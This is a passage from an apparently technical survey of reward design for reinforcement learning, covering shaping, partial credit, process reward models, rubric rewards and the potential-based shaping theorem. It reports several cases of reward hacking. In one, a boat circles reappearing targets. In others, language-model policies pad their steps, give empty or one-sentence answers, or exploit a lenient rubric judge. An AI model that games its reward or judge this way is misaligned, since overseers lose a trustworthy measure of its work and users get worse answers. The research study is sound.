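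*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that shaping can lower the best achievable performance, for example by teaching a car to follow slow traffic indefinitely. It still recommends using shaping carefully until a better method appears.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, tested whether driving needs the help. They began with a popular shaped reward called Roach, which adds up terms for the desired speed, position and orientation. A hand-written driving program computes what is desired. They compared it with a much simpler reward for each time step:

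r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the step. Each factor p is 1 unless the car breaks a minor rule, such as the speed limit, which lowers it below 1. A collision ends the episode. The penalty T is 1 for a collision or for running a red light, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average driving score, out of 100, for cars trained on each reward with PPO in a simulator, using two sizes of mini-batch (the set of samples used for each gradient step).

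| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped (Roach) | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

With small batches, the shaped reward worked better, as one would expect if dense guidance makes learning easier. With large batches, the cars that trained on it got stuck. On many routes they did not drive at all, because a stationary car still scored well on position and orientation. Cars sometimes also learned to wait at green lights for the next red, because red phases were long and a car standing at a red light earned the full reward for correct speed. A later version of the simple design rose from 31 to 64 points when the team used 30 times as much data and still larger batches.

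This is good evidence that an auxiliary reward that helps in a small experiment can ruin training at a larger scale. It does not test Christiano's proposal, because both rewards stayed the same throughout training. It also does not show that sparse reward works better, because the car earns reward for route completion with every metre it drives.

The simple reward can be criticized too, because it would fail the crash comparison of Knox and colleagues. A full route is worth 100 points, so a car that crashes halfway earns about 49 and a parked car earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues designed the reward so that a perfect drive is best under both it and the benchmark's score, but that doesn't show whether it ranks imperfect drives as people would.

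### Learners that should keep the proxy

A more direct challenge to Christiano's third premise, that the learner can eventually drop the proxy, starts from the observation that a reward both evaluates behaviour for the designer and guides the learner. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) formalises the case in which the designer and the learner are distinct and the designer may observe more than the learner does. Once the two roles of reward are separated, the reward that best guides the learner need not match the designer's standard of evaluation.

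Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into an optimisation problem, usually called the *optimal reward problem*. Let U be the designer's objective, and let h(r) be everything that happens in the life of a learner with reward r. The optimal reward is

r* = arg max over r of E[U(h(r))]

The designer's own objective is one of the candidates for r, so by definition the optimal reward never does worse.

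In one experiment, a learner in a small grid with two boxes could eat only by opening a closed box and acting on the next step. The objective was the amount of food eaten. In one version, the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 of the learner's 20,000 steps. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one favoured opening boxes as well as eating. A learner with this reward practised opening boxes during the first half, so it was ready when food appeared. Some other reward functions led to even more box-opening but left the learner too little time to eat.

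This result is still compatible with annealing. The Q-learner could observe everything it needed, and with enough time it would presumably have learned to eat well from a reward for food alone. The reward for opening boxes compensated for its short lifetime, and a designer could have withdrawn that reward once the Q-learner could open boxes.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) studied three agents with limits that practice does not remove. Each hunted for worms in a small grid. The first could see a worm only when standing on it, and could not remember which corridors it had searched. The second could not tell two squares in a dark room apart. The third could not represent how a fan's wind depended on the worm's position. For each agent, the researchers searched for the reward that led it to eat the most worms. The table shows worms eaten per 1,000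 steps. The comparison agent has a working memory in the first task and avoids the troublesome area in the other two.

| Learner's defect | Random actions | Reward for worms only | Best reward found | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory of searched corridors | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Cannot tell dark squares apart | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Cannot represent the wind | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

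In the first task, a learner rewarded with the designer's exact objective did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the learner had not taken recently in the same place. This kept it moving from corridor to corridor, which partly made up for its lack of memory. In the dark room, the learner rewarded only for worms kept entering and leaving by the same side, because it predicted that it would come out on the other. The best reward penalised it for visiting places it predicted badly, so it took the long way round.

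Annealing these rewards until only worms are rewarded would presumably bring the old behaviour back, because the defects would still be there. A learner can therefore drop the proxy only if training removes the weakness that the proxy compensates for. Training can raise a low pass rate, but it can't give the learner a memory that its design lacks.

In a further experiment, Sorg and colleagues varied how many steps ahead a learner could plan. The best reward sometimes helped as much as two extra steps of planning, but its advantage over the designer's reward disappeared once the learner could plan the eight steps that the task required. They conjecture that an unlimited learner never needs a reward different from the designer's. Improving the learner may therefore substitute for improving the reward, and a reward that suits one learner may hinder a more capable one. Knox similarly reports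 that the best reward in one learning setting can be inferior in another.

Searching for the best reward also requires an objective that the designer can compute for each candidate. The optimal reward problem therefore keeps the problem statement fixed, as Christiano wants, and differs from Christiano's position only on which reward the learner should receive. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, comes close to a compromise. Its method adjusts the learner's reward during the learner's lifetime by following the gradient of the designer's objective. The objective then determines how much of the auxiliary reward to keep, whereas an annealing schedule would fix this in advance.

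### When nobody can write the true objective

All of these proposals need a true objective that somebody can compute, and the email example doesn't have one. The designer wants an email that serves the user well, but can only write a checklist: the right recipient, the correct meeting time, a polite ending. Training might begin with partial credit for each item and anneal towards a reward for the full list. That final reward is still a proxy, and if nothing replaces it, the policy is trained on the proxy even if the designer calls it a hint.

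Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a learner should treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. For Singh and colleagues the limited party is the learner, but here it is the designer, who thinks of some situations and overlooks others. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

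P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β measures the designer's competence. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate true reward.

In the paper's example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target. The robot later meets lava, which the designer never considered. Suppose two candidate true rewards are equally likely at first, and only one gives a penalty for lava, of 100 points. The training environment had no lava, so the written reward fits both candidates equally well and their probabilities stay at one half. If a path through lava gains 4 points before any penalty, its expected gain is 4 − 50 = −46, and the robot goes around. A robot that took the written reward literally would go through the lava. In grid-world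 tests, the method combined with cautious planning did substantially better than following the written reward literally.

One of the paper's approximations also supports Christiano's claim that proxies and demonstrations are the same kind of hint. It computes how a robot would behave in the training environment under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as a set of demonstrations. A reward written by a more competent designer counts as more demonstrations.

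But knowing where a reward is unreliable does not reveal the true objective. A robot can usually go around lava when the reward for crossing it is uncertain, whereas a model has to choose or ask when it is unclear whether the user wants a frank email or a tactful one.

Christiano proposes keeping human judgement as the objective but consulting it less often. A person evaluates some of the emails, the checklist serves as a hint, and the learning method has to use both. The person can compare two emails instead of scoring each one, which people do more reliably. Comparisons can also reveal a bad checklist, as the crash comparison did for bad driving rewards. One pair of emails is enough if everyone would rank them one way and the checklist ranks them the other way.

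Christiano considers an imperfect reward good enough if, when two outcomes have the same expected reward, the agent cannot predict which one people would prefer. A checklist might meet this standard for a weak model but not for a stronger one that can tell which of two emails with the same score is stilted and which is good.

A sparse reward becomes even sparser when a person judges only a few of the emails. If one email in 100 is good and the person reads one in 1,000 at random, they find one good email in every 100,000. The checklist can help without being part of the reward, by selecting which emails the person reads. If half of the emails that satisfy it are good, then half of what the person reads will be good. But they will never see a good email that fails the checklist, so reading some of the rejected ones is worthwhile too.

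## Partial credit for incomplete success

Partial credit is an auxiliary reward for completing part of a task. In the date-sorting task, a program that passes seven of the ten tests might earn 0.7 instead of 0. Failing programs can then earn different rewards, so GRPO can learn from them unless they all earn the same reward, for example because every one contains a syntax error.

The forms of partial credit differ mainly in who supplies the extra information and what it costs.

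| What earns credit | Example | Source of the information | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share of the final result | Tests passed, items in the right order | The program that already checks for success | Almost nothing |
| Milestones | Intermediate results in a proof | A reference solution, and a judge that recognises each milestone | One solution per task, plus the judge |
| Correct steps | Each line of a derivation | Human annotators, or a model trained to imitate them | Labels for a great many steps |
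| Points on a rubric | A medical answer that mentions side effects | A checklist for each prompt, and a judge | Writing the checklists, plus the judge |

The judge is usually another language model, so it can make mistakes.

### A share of the final result

When success has many parts, the program that checks for it can usually count how many were achieved. The DELTA experiment initially rewarded its models for each test passed. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed between two and eight paragraphs from a long, ordinary document, shuffled them, and trained a model to put them back in order. A perfect order received a reward of 1. An imperfect order that used each paragraph exactly once received a reward equal to the fraction of paragraphs in the right place, and any other answer received 0.

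A random ordering of eight paragraphs has a 1 in 40,320 chance of being perfect, but on average it puts one paragraph in the right place. Some attempts place more paragraphs correctly than others, so a group of rollouts nearly always contains better and worse attempts to compare.

The team also trained the models with a reward for perfect orders only, then tested them on RULER, a benchmark for handling long texts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did about as well without partial credit as with it, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M did much worse. Xiao and colleagues suspect that successes were too rare to keep Qwen's training stable. General ability doesn't explain the difference, since Llama scored lower than Qwen on RULER before training (58.8 against 68.9). Training began with only two missing paragraphs, where a guess is right half the time, so even the strict reward was not sparse at first. Those early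 rewards may have been enough to train Llama without partial credit, but not Qwen.

Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for their film line according to its spelling. If D is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the output into the line, and n is the length of the longer text, the reward is

r = max(0, 1 − D/n)

With the edit-distance reward, Qwen3-1.7B learned to produce the exact line 48.8 per cent of the time, compared with 10.0 per cent under the all-or-nothing reward. Qwen2-1.5B reached only 7.0 per cent, and Qwen3-8B stayed at zero. A copy of Qwen3-1.7B that had first practised the line ended up producing the exact line less often with the edit-distance reward than with the all-or-nothing reward. The line has 68 characters, so a version with one wrong letter earns about 0.985, and correcting the letter adds only about 0.015.

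### Judging steps and measuring progress

A process reward gives credit during the attempt, which also helps with delay, because the model can learn which part of a long solution was good. The reward usually comes from a *process reward model*, a network that scores each step of a solution. Many of these models learn from human labels of correct and incorrect steps. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on PRM800K, a large public collection of such labels. The alternative is to have a model finish the solution many times from each step and count the correct answers, which needs no annotators but takes a lot of computation.

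A correct step is not necessarily a useful one. Restating the question is correct and gets nowhere, while an unsuccessful experiment may lead to the right idea. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore define the reward for a step as the change it makes in the chance of success. They call the policy that finishes the solution a *prover*. If Q(s) is the probability that the prover reaches the right answer from state s, a step from s to s′ earns

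Q(s′) − Q(s)

If the prover succeeds 30 per cent of the time before a step and 50 per cent of the time afterwards, the step earns +0.2. Restating the question earns about 0, and a mistake that lowers the chance to 10 per cent earns −0.2. Using Q(s′) alone would make a step's reward also depend on the quality of the earlier steps, so a poor step that lowers the chance from 60 to 55 per cent would earn more than a good one that raises it from 20 to 40 per cent.

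The model trains on the outcome reward plus a multiple of this progress reward. The prover must be a different policy from the one in training, because policy-gradient methods already use the policy's own advantages, so adding them again adds no information. The prover also needs a suitable level of skill. A very strong prover can solve the problem from almost anywhere, so Q is near 1 before and after every step. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a model with a strong prover's Q itself, the model learned only to rephrase the question, which the prover could still solve.

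At the other extreme, if no continuation ever succeeds, Q is 0 in every state, and every step earns 0 − 0 = 0. A common choice of prover, the best of K attempts by the policy itself, doesn't avoid this. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the best of K succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

A step that raises p from 0.01 to 0.05 raises the success rate of the best of four attempts from about 0.04 to 0.19, so its reward is about 0.15 instead of 0.04. But when p = 0, the success rate of the best of K attempts is 0 for every K. Even when p is 0.001, an estimate of Q from 20 sampled continuations is 0 about 98 per cent of the time. Progress rewards failed to get training started on path-finding in star-shaped graphs, where the model never succeeded. A judge of correctness or a list of milestones can still distinguish between hopeless attempts, because its information doesn't come from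 the learner's successes.

The gains can be large when the starting policy does sometimes succeed. Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Adding progress rewards gave more than 7 per cent higher test accuracy than outcome rewards alone, and matched the outcome-only result with about a sixth as many samples. The smaller model was the better prover for both. After training, the models also solved more of the problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. This supports the view that the limits Yue and colleagues found depend partly on the reward.

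### Credit from earlier solutions

If the learner never succeeds, a solution from another source can show what progress looks like. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) uses a single reference solution for each task. It divides the solution into *reasoning points*, such as a lemma or an intermediate value, and defines φ(s) as the number of points an attempt has reached in state s. A segment of the attempt from s to s′ earns a reward of φ(s′) − φ(s).

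An attempt may reach the answer by a different route and skip some of the points. The method counts a skipped point as reached once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it, so a correct answer is always credited with every point. A failed attempt with four points out of five therefore can't outscore a success. Fu and colleagues prove that if some policy reaches the answer every time, the best policies under this reward are exactly the best policies under the outcome reward. If no policy does, one that reliably gets most of the points can still score higher than one that sometimes reaches the answer.

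They also calculate how partial credit affects the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient, which is its average size relative to its random variation between rollouts. Suppose a task has n points and the model reaches each with probability p once it has the prerequisites. With an outcome reward, the ratio shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). For p = 0.5 and n = 20, this factor is about 0.001. Averaging N rollouts improves the ratio only by √N, so compensating for this factor takes roughly a million rollouts. If the whole attempt receives credit for the fraction of points it reached, the ratio shrinks only as 1/√n. Crediting each segment separately gives a still higher ratio, because luck on one part of the task adds less noise to learning another. When the parts are independent, the ratio grows with n.

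The table gives success rates for Qwen3-1.7B on artificial arithmetic problems after equal amounts of training. Larger values of n mean longer chains of reasoning. A Gemini model judged the points and, for the process reward, the logical consistency of each segment.

| Reward | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
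| Process reward for consistency | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points, credited to the whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, credited to each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the shortest problems, the outcome reward did slightly better than credit for each segment, but on the longer ones it barely improved on no training. Judging consistency worked worst of all the rewards on the short problems, which fits the argument that correctness and progress are different. The benefit was much smaller on real competition problems. Progressive point matching scored 37.9 per cent on HMMT, a student competition, against 35.4 for the outcome reward, but it scored lower on the 2025 AIME, with 53.5 against 56.0.

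In another experiment, Fu and colleagues used problems that they chose because the base model had failed all 16 attempts at them. They trained one policy with a limit of 4,000 tokens per attempt and another with 8,000, then tested both with 16,000. The policy trained with the shorter limit did better, while the other had learned to guess an answer and stop. They argue that 8,000 tokens was barely enough to reach an answer, which pressured the policy to hurry, whereas the policy limited to 4,000 never finished and got all its reward from careful intermediate work.

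A learner that already succeeds occasionally can supply its own examples. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, train a classifier to distinguish actions in a robot's successful episodes from those in its failures. Let w⁺(s, a) be how often action a occurs in state s, at a given step, in successful episodes, and let w⁻(s, a) be the same for failed ones. The reward is

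r = outcome reward + λ · clip(log(w⁺/w⁻))

where λ is a weight and the clip keeps the logarithm between −β and β. An action more typical of success than of failure earns a bonus, and one more typical of failure incurs a penalty.

Tsao and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment with exact counts, any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the outcome reward. A policy that abandons the actions that have led to success and never returns to them receives the minimum, −β, at every remaining step. Following the rest of an earlier successful episode would have given it at least −β per step plus the reward for success. However, the reward favours familiar routes, because an action that appears in no successful episode also receives −β, even if it would work.

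In practice, the classifier only estimates the ratio, and real robots are not deterministic. The method still raised success above 80 per cent on three tasks with a real robot arm, such as opening a drawer. With the outcome reward alone, two of the three tasks did not improve. On four simulated tasks that a large pretrained policy already solved 10 to 30 per cent of the time, the method roughly halved the steps needed to reach 90 per cent success. For a policy that started at zero per cent, the team had to supply 200 demonstrations, and the method then did no better than GAIL, an older technique that imitates demonstrations and ignores the outcome reward.

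### Collecting the same credit again

Partial credit can mislead a learner long before anyone tries to withdraw it. In the best-known example, from 2016, OpenAI trained a learner on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The boat found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely, catching fire and hitting other boats. It never finished the race but scored, on average, about 20 per cent more than human players.

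Clay and colleagues warn that language models also often repeat early steps that earned credit, so they deducted 0.3 from looping attempts at their AIME problem. The more direct fix is to reward each milestone only once. The boat would then have earned nothing more after its first lap of the lagoon. Progressive point matching rewards each point only once, because reaching it again does not increase the number of points reached.

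If an agent can lose progress during an attempt, the designer has to subtract reward for losses at the same rate as they add it for gains, so that the two cancel over a round trip. Otherwise the agent can collect reward by repeatedly retreating and advancing, like the robot in Knox's example that stepped back and forth.

### Padding and empty answers

Standard reinforcement learning adds up the rewards of all the steps, so a solution can earn more just by having more steps. Ten harmless remarks that score 0.9 each earn 9 points, while a correct five-step solution earns at most 5 if steps are capped at 1 point each. Cheng and colleagues observed this effect when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on summed step scores. The process reward model gave high scores to preliminary thinking and low ones to faulty attempts at a solution, so the policy learned to think without solving anything. Training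 collapsed by training step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 to about 30.

Their repair is to score a solution by its weakest step:

return = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

Extra steps can then never raise the return. With this rule, the same model reached 49.3, compared with 48.3 with a pass/fail reward, and it matched the pass/fail run's accuracy in about 30 per cent as many training steps.

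But scoring a solution by its weakest step favors solutions with few steps that could go wrong. At around step 270, the policy began to answer with irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you" or with nothing at all. The judge scored each step with no indication that it was the last, so it did not mark these answers down. Cheng and colleagues largely solved this by also giving the policy pass/fail rewards on a tenth of the training problems. Training remained stable, and the average score rose to 53.3. The version that summed its step scores still failed with the same addition.

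In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of failure in a small Qwen model trained on AIME problems with step scores and no outcome reward. One judge estimated the chance of success at each step, and its estimate for the last step served as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent. To measure how much of the increase came from style, the team reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's average was 0.246, so wording accounted for about 43 per cent of the gain.

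The other judge looked for errors in each step of a solution, and the lowest step score was the reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. These tests are harsh because a model with 1.5 billion parameters can solve very few AIME problems, but a designer would most want partial credit when success is that rare.

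Changing the judge may only lead the policy to exploit it in a different way. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a policy that stopped giving empty answers but put its entire solution into one long step, so the judge could give only one score. Dividing the text in a fixed way prevents this particular exploit, as when Fu and colleagues cut each attempt into four pieces of equal length, regardless of how the model divided its steps.

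### Settling for most of the task

A learner can also settle for a partial solution without gaming the reward. If a date-sorting program earns 0.9 for passing nine of ten tests, passing the tenth adds only 0.1. Suppose a rewrite would either pass all ten tests or break the program and earn nothing. The rewrite has a higher expected reward than the existing program only if it works more than 90 per cent of the time.

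Capping the reward for incomplete work makes the risky rewrite more attractive. Suppose a failed program receives w times the share of tests it passes, and a fully correct one receives 1. With w = 0.5, passing nine of the ten tests is worth 0.45, so attempting the rewrite raises the expected reward if it works more than 45 per cent of the time. But a cap does not rank every pair of policies correctly. In the earlier comparison, the policy that passes every test one time in five still averages 0.2, and the one that always passes nine averages 0.9w, so the first ranks higher, as it should, only if w is below about 0.22.

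Clay and colleagues used a cap in their AIME experiment. They worried that equal credit of, say, 0.15 per step would encourage the model to complete three steps and stop. They therefore gave the five milestones weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, so that later steps were worth more. The milestones add up to 0.6, and only the right answer earns 1. They also gave 0.6 for the answer 118, which a solver gets by forgetting to subtract a point that it has counted twice. (The correct answer is 117.)

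The ordinary model still learned to solve the problem, so the partial credit did not hold it back. The suppressed copy averaged about 0.6, the most a wrong answer can earn, so it had apparently learned to collect all of the partial credit and nothing else. This isn't quite a case of settling for partial credit, because earlier training had specifically taught the copy to avoid the right answer, and it may never have found that answer and earned the remaining 0.4.

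In GRPO, a cap on partial credit has no effect on a group in which every attempt fails. Halving all the partial credits halves both the differences between them and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. The cap can matter only when some attempts in the group succeed completely, and a policy that has learned to reliably come close may no longer produce any.

### Rubrics

For open-ended questions in fields such as medicine, partial credit may be the only reward available. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer, each with a weight wₖ. The judge sets sₖ to 1 if the answer meets criterion k and to 0 otherwise. With positive weights, the usual reward is

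R = (sum of wₖsₖ) / (sum of wₖ)

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a model can make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting several easy ones. If recommending the right drug has a weight of 3 and four routine pieces of advice have a weight of 1 each, an answer with the wrong drug still earns 4/7. The paper's solution is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Larger groups reduce the opportunity to compensate but make the reward sparser, and a single group containing every criterion would restore the all-or-nothing reward.

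A policy can also exploit the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a more accurate one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they had three stronger models check whether the policy deserved credit for the criteria it had just begun to receive credit for. The table shows the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three rejected.

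| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, wrongly accepted only about 10 per cent of the medical criteria. The error rate was much higher among criteria newly credited during training, because training reinforces whatever the judge accepts, including its mistakes. In many of these errors, the judge credited an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the better judge was still improving when training ended.

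*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly removing some criteria at every training step, so that the policy cannot tailor its answers to one fixed list. This makes any particular criterion harder to exploit, but it doesn't add criteria that the rubric lacks. Mahmoud and colleagues found that missing criteria caused problems even with the better judge. Strong models that graded with the rubric rated the trained policy's answers higher, while strong models that graded without it rated the original model's answers higher. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

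Two further proposals try to improve the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects and repairs them before training begins. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors, while trying to preserve what the original rubric required. Changing the rubric during training can counter new exploits, but a rise in the policy's score may then reflect easier criteria instead of better answers. The designer therefore still needs a separate measure of quality that stays the same, such as the judges without a rubric.

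## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to balance and then ride to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the half of each circle that approached the goal and losing none on the other half.

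In an example adapted from Klassen, a bicycle can ride from A to B to C to D. From D it can either return to A or enter the goal, which gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode. All other moves give a reward of -1. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each of the three moves from A to D.

| Move | Original reward | With a bonus for progress | With a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
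| A to B | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| B to C | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| C to D | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| D back to A | −1 | −1 | −10 |
| Whole lap | −4 | +5 | −4 |

With the bonus, a lap earns 5 and riding straight to the goal earns 106, so a bicycle that keeps circling has earned more after 22 laps. Circling forever is still worth more under mild discounting. With γ = 0.99, it is worth about 126, and riding straight to the goal is worth about 103.

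The last column shows the repair. The designer gives each place a number, called its *potential*: 0 for A, 3 for B, 6 for C and 9 for D. On each move, the agent receives the change in potential on top of the original reward. Each forward move still adds a bonus of 3, but the move from D back to A subtracts an extra 9, so the reward for a lap totals −4, as it did under the original reward.

### The theorem and two proofs

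Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this works in general. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. A shaping reward is *potential-based* if a move from state s to state s′ earns

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor of the task. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal for R + F is also optimal for R, and vice versa. It doesn't require Φ to be accurate. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

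The original proof, which Klassen sets out, uses the Bellman equation. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The first three terms in the brackets are R + F, so the equation is the Bellman equation of the shaped task with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. That equation has only one solution, so the optimal values of the shaped task are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping therefore subtracts the same number, Φ(s), from the value of every action in a state, and the best action stays the best. To show that a policy optimal in the shaped task is also optimal in the original, *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026)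 starts from the shaped task and applies the same argument to −F.

A second proof adds up the shaping rewards over a rollout. For three moves the sum is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Everything in the middle cancels. For a rollout of T moves, the shaped return G′ is

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this with potential energy in physics, where the change between two points does not depend on the route. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and Φ bounded, the middle term goes to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, which the learner's actions cannot change.

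This second proof also shows that shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best, because shaping changes every policy's return by the same constant. A policy that falls 2 points short of the best before shaping still falls 2 points short afterwards. Potential-based shaping therefore cannot reverse the order of two policies the way partial credit did in the date-sorting task.

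### Whether any other addition is safe

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task, any shaping reward that does not have the potential-based form will make a worse policy look optimal in at least one task.

As Jenner and colleagues explain, the original converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about how actions change the state, so any action might lead from any state to any other. In a grid, this would include jumping from one corner to the opposite one. They prove the converse under a weaker assumption, which lets the designer rule out some transitions, for example because the task is a grid and only the position of the walls is unknown. The proof requires only that, wherever a state could lead to two different successors, different actions might lead to each. Potential-based shaping is then still the only addition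 guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged for every original reward and all the dynamics that the designer hasn't ruled out.

Other auxiliary rewards can still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task, and neither version rules this out. Suppose each correct digit on the combination lock earns 0.1 and the learner keeps this reward whether or not the lock opens. The theorem doesn't cover this case, but the best policy is still to enter the right code, because it earns the most digit rewards as well as the prize. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. A designer who knows the task well thus has more freedom than the converse suggests, but has to check each addition separately.

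### The ideal potential

Any potential is safe, but only a good one helps. Klassen notes that the optimal value function V*, which gives the expected return from each state under the best policy, makes learning especially easy. With Φ = V*, the average shaped reward for an action is

E[R + γV*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

This is 0 for the best action and negative for every other action. The learner can recognise a mistake from the next reward, so the reward horizon is 1.

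On the silent lock with γ = 1, V* is 1 as long as every digit so far is right and 0 after the first wrong one. The shaping reward is therefore −1 at the first wrong digit and 0 at every other digit before the end, which turns the silent lock into a clicking one. Writing down this potential requires knowing the code, so in practice designers use a rough estimate of V*.

The experiments in the 1999 paper tried two such estimates. In the first task, a learner had to cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite one, at a cost of 1 per step. A move went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. An attempt to approach the goal therefore gains about 0.8 squares on average, and a natural guess at V* is

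Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal in squares) / 0.8

A step toward the goal then earns −1 + 1.25 = 0.25, and a step away earns −2.25. Except near the edges, trying to approach the goal earns 0 on average, as it would with the true V*. Both this potential and ½Φ₀, which underestimates every distance by half, made learning faster than it was without shaping.

In the second task, the learner had to pick up four flags in order before going to the goal. Here the potential depended on the number of flags n already picked up:

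Φ₀(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where t is an estimate of the number of steps required. If t is 20, the potential rises from −18 to −14 with the first flag and by another 4 with each later one. This amounts to a milestone reward that the learner cannot collect twice, and it too accelerated learning, as did a more finely tuned version.

Designers can also compute a potential from a simplified task. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) did this for a maze of eight rooms in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. They first solved a small version whose states are the rooms and whose actions are moves between connected rooms. They then used each room's value as the potential for every square in that room of the full maze.

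### Shaping as a starting guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found that the whole effect of a potential on Q-learning can be had without any shaping reward. Consider two learners. The first receives the shaping reward and starts with a table of estimates Q₀(s, a). The second receives only the original reward but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Each learner updates an estimate by a fraction of its error, which for the first learner is

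r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and for the second is

r + γ maxₐ′ (Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)) − (Q(s, a) + Φ(s))

These are the same number, so if the two learners have the same experiences, their tables always differ by exactly Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect a rule that chooses actions by comparing their estimates only with one another. Almost all the usual rules work this way, including choosing the action with the highest estimate, with or without a small probability of choosing at random instead.

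For a tabular learner, potential-based shaping therefore amounts to setting the initial value function, as Sutton and Barto recommend doing in place of auxiliary rewards. This explains why a wrong potential can badly delay the final result but cannot change it. Wiewiora cites work by Koenig and Simmons, which implies that a potential that sets the initial values too low can make the search take exponential time.

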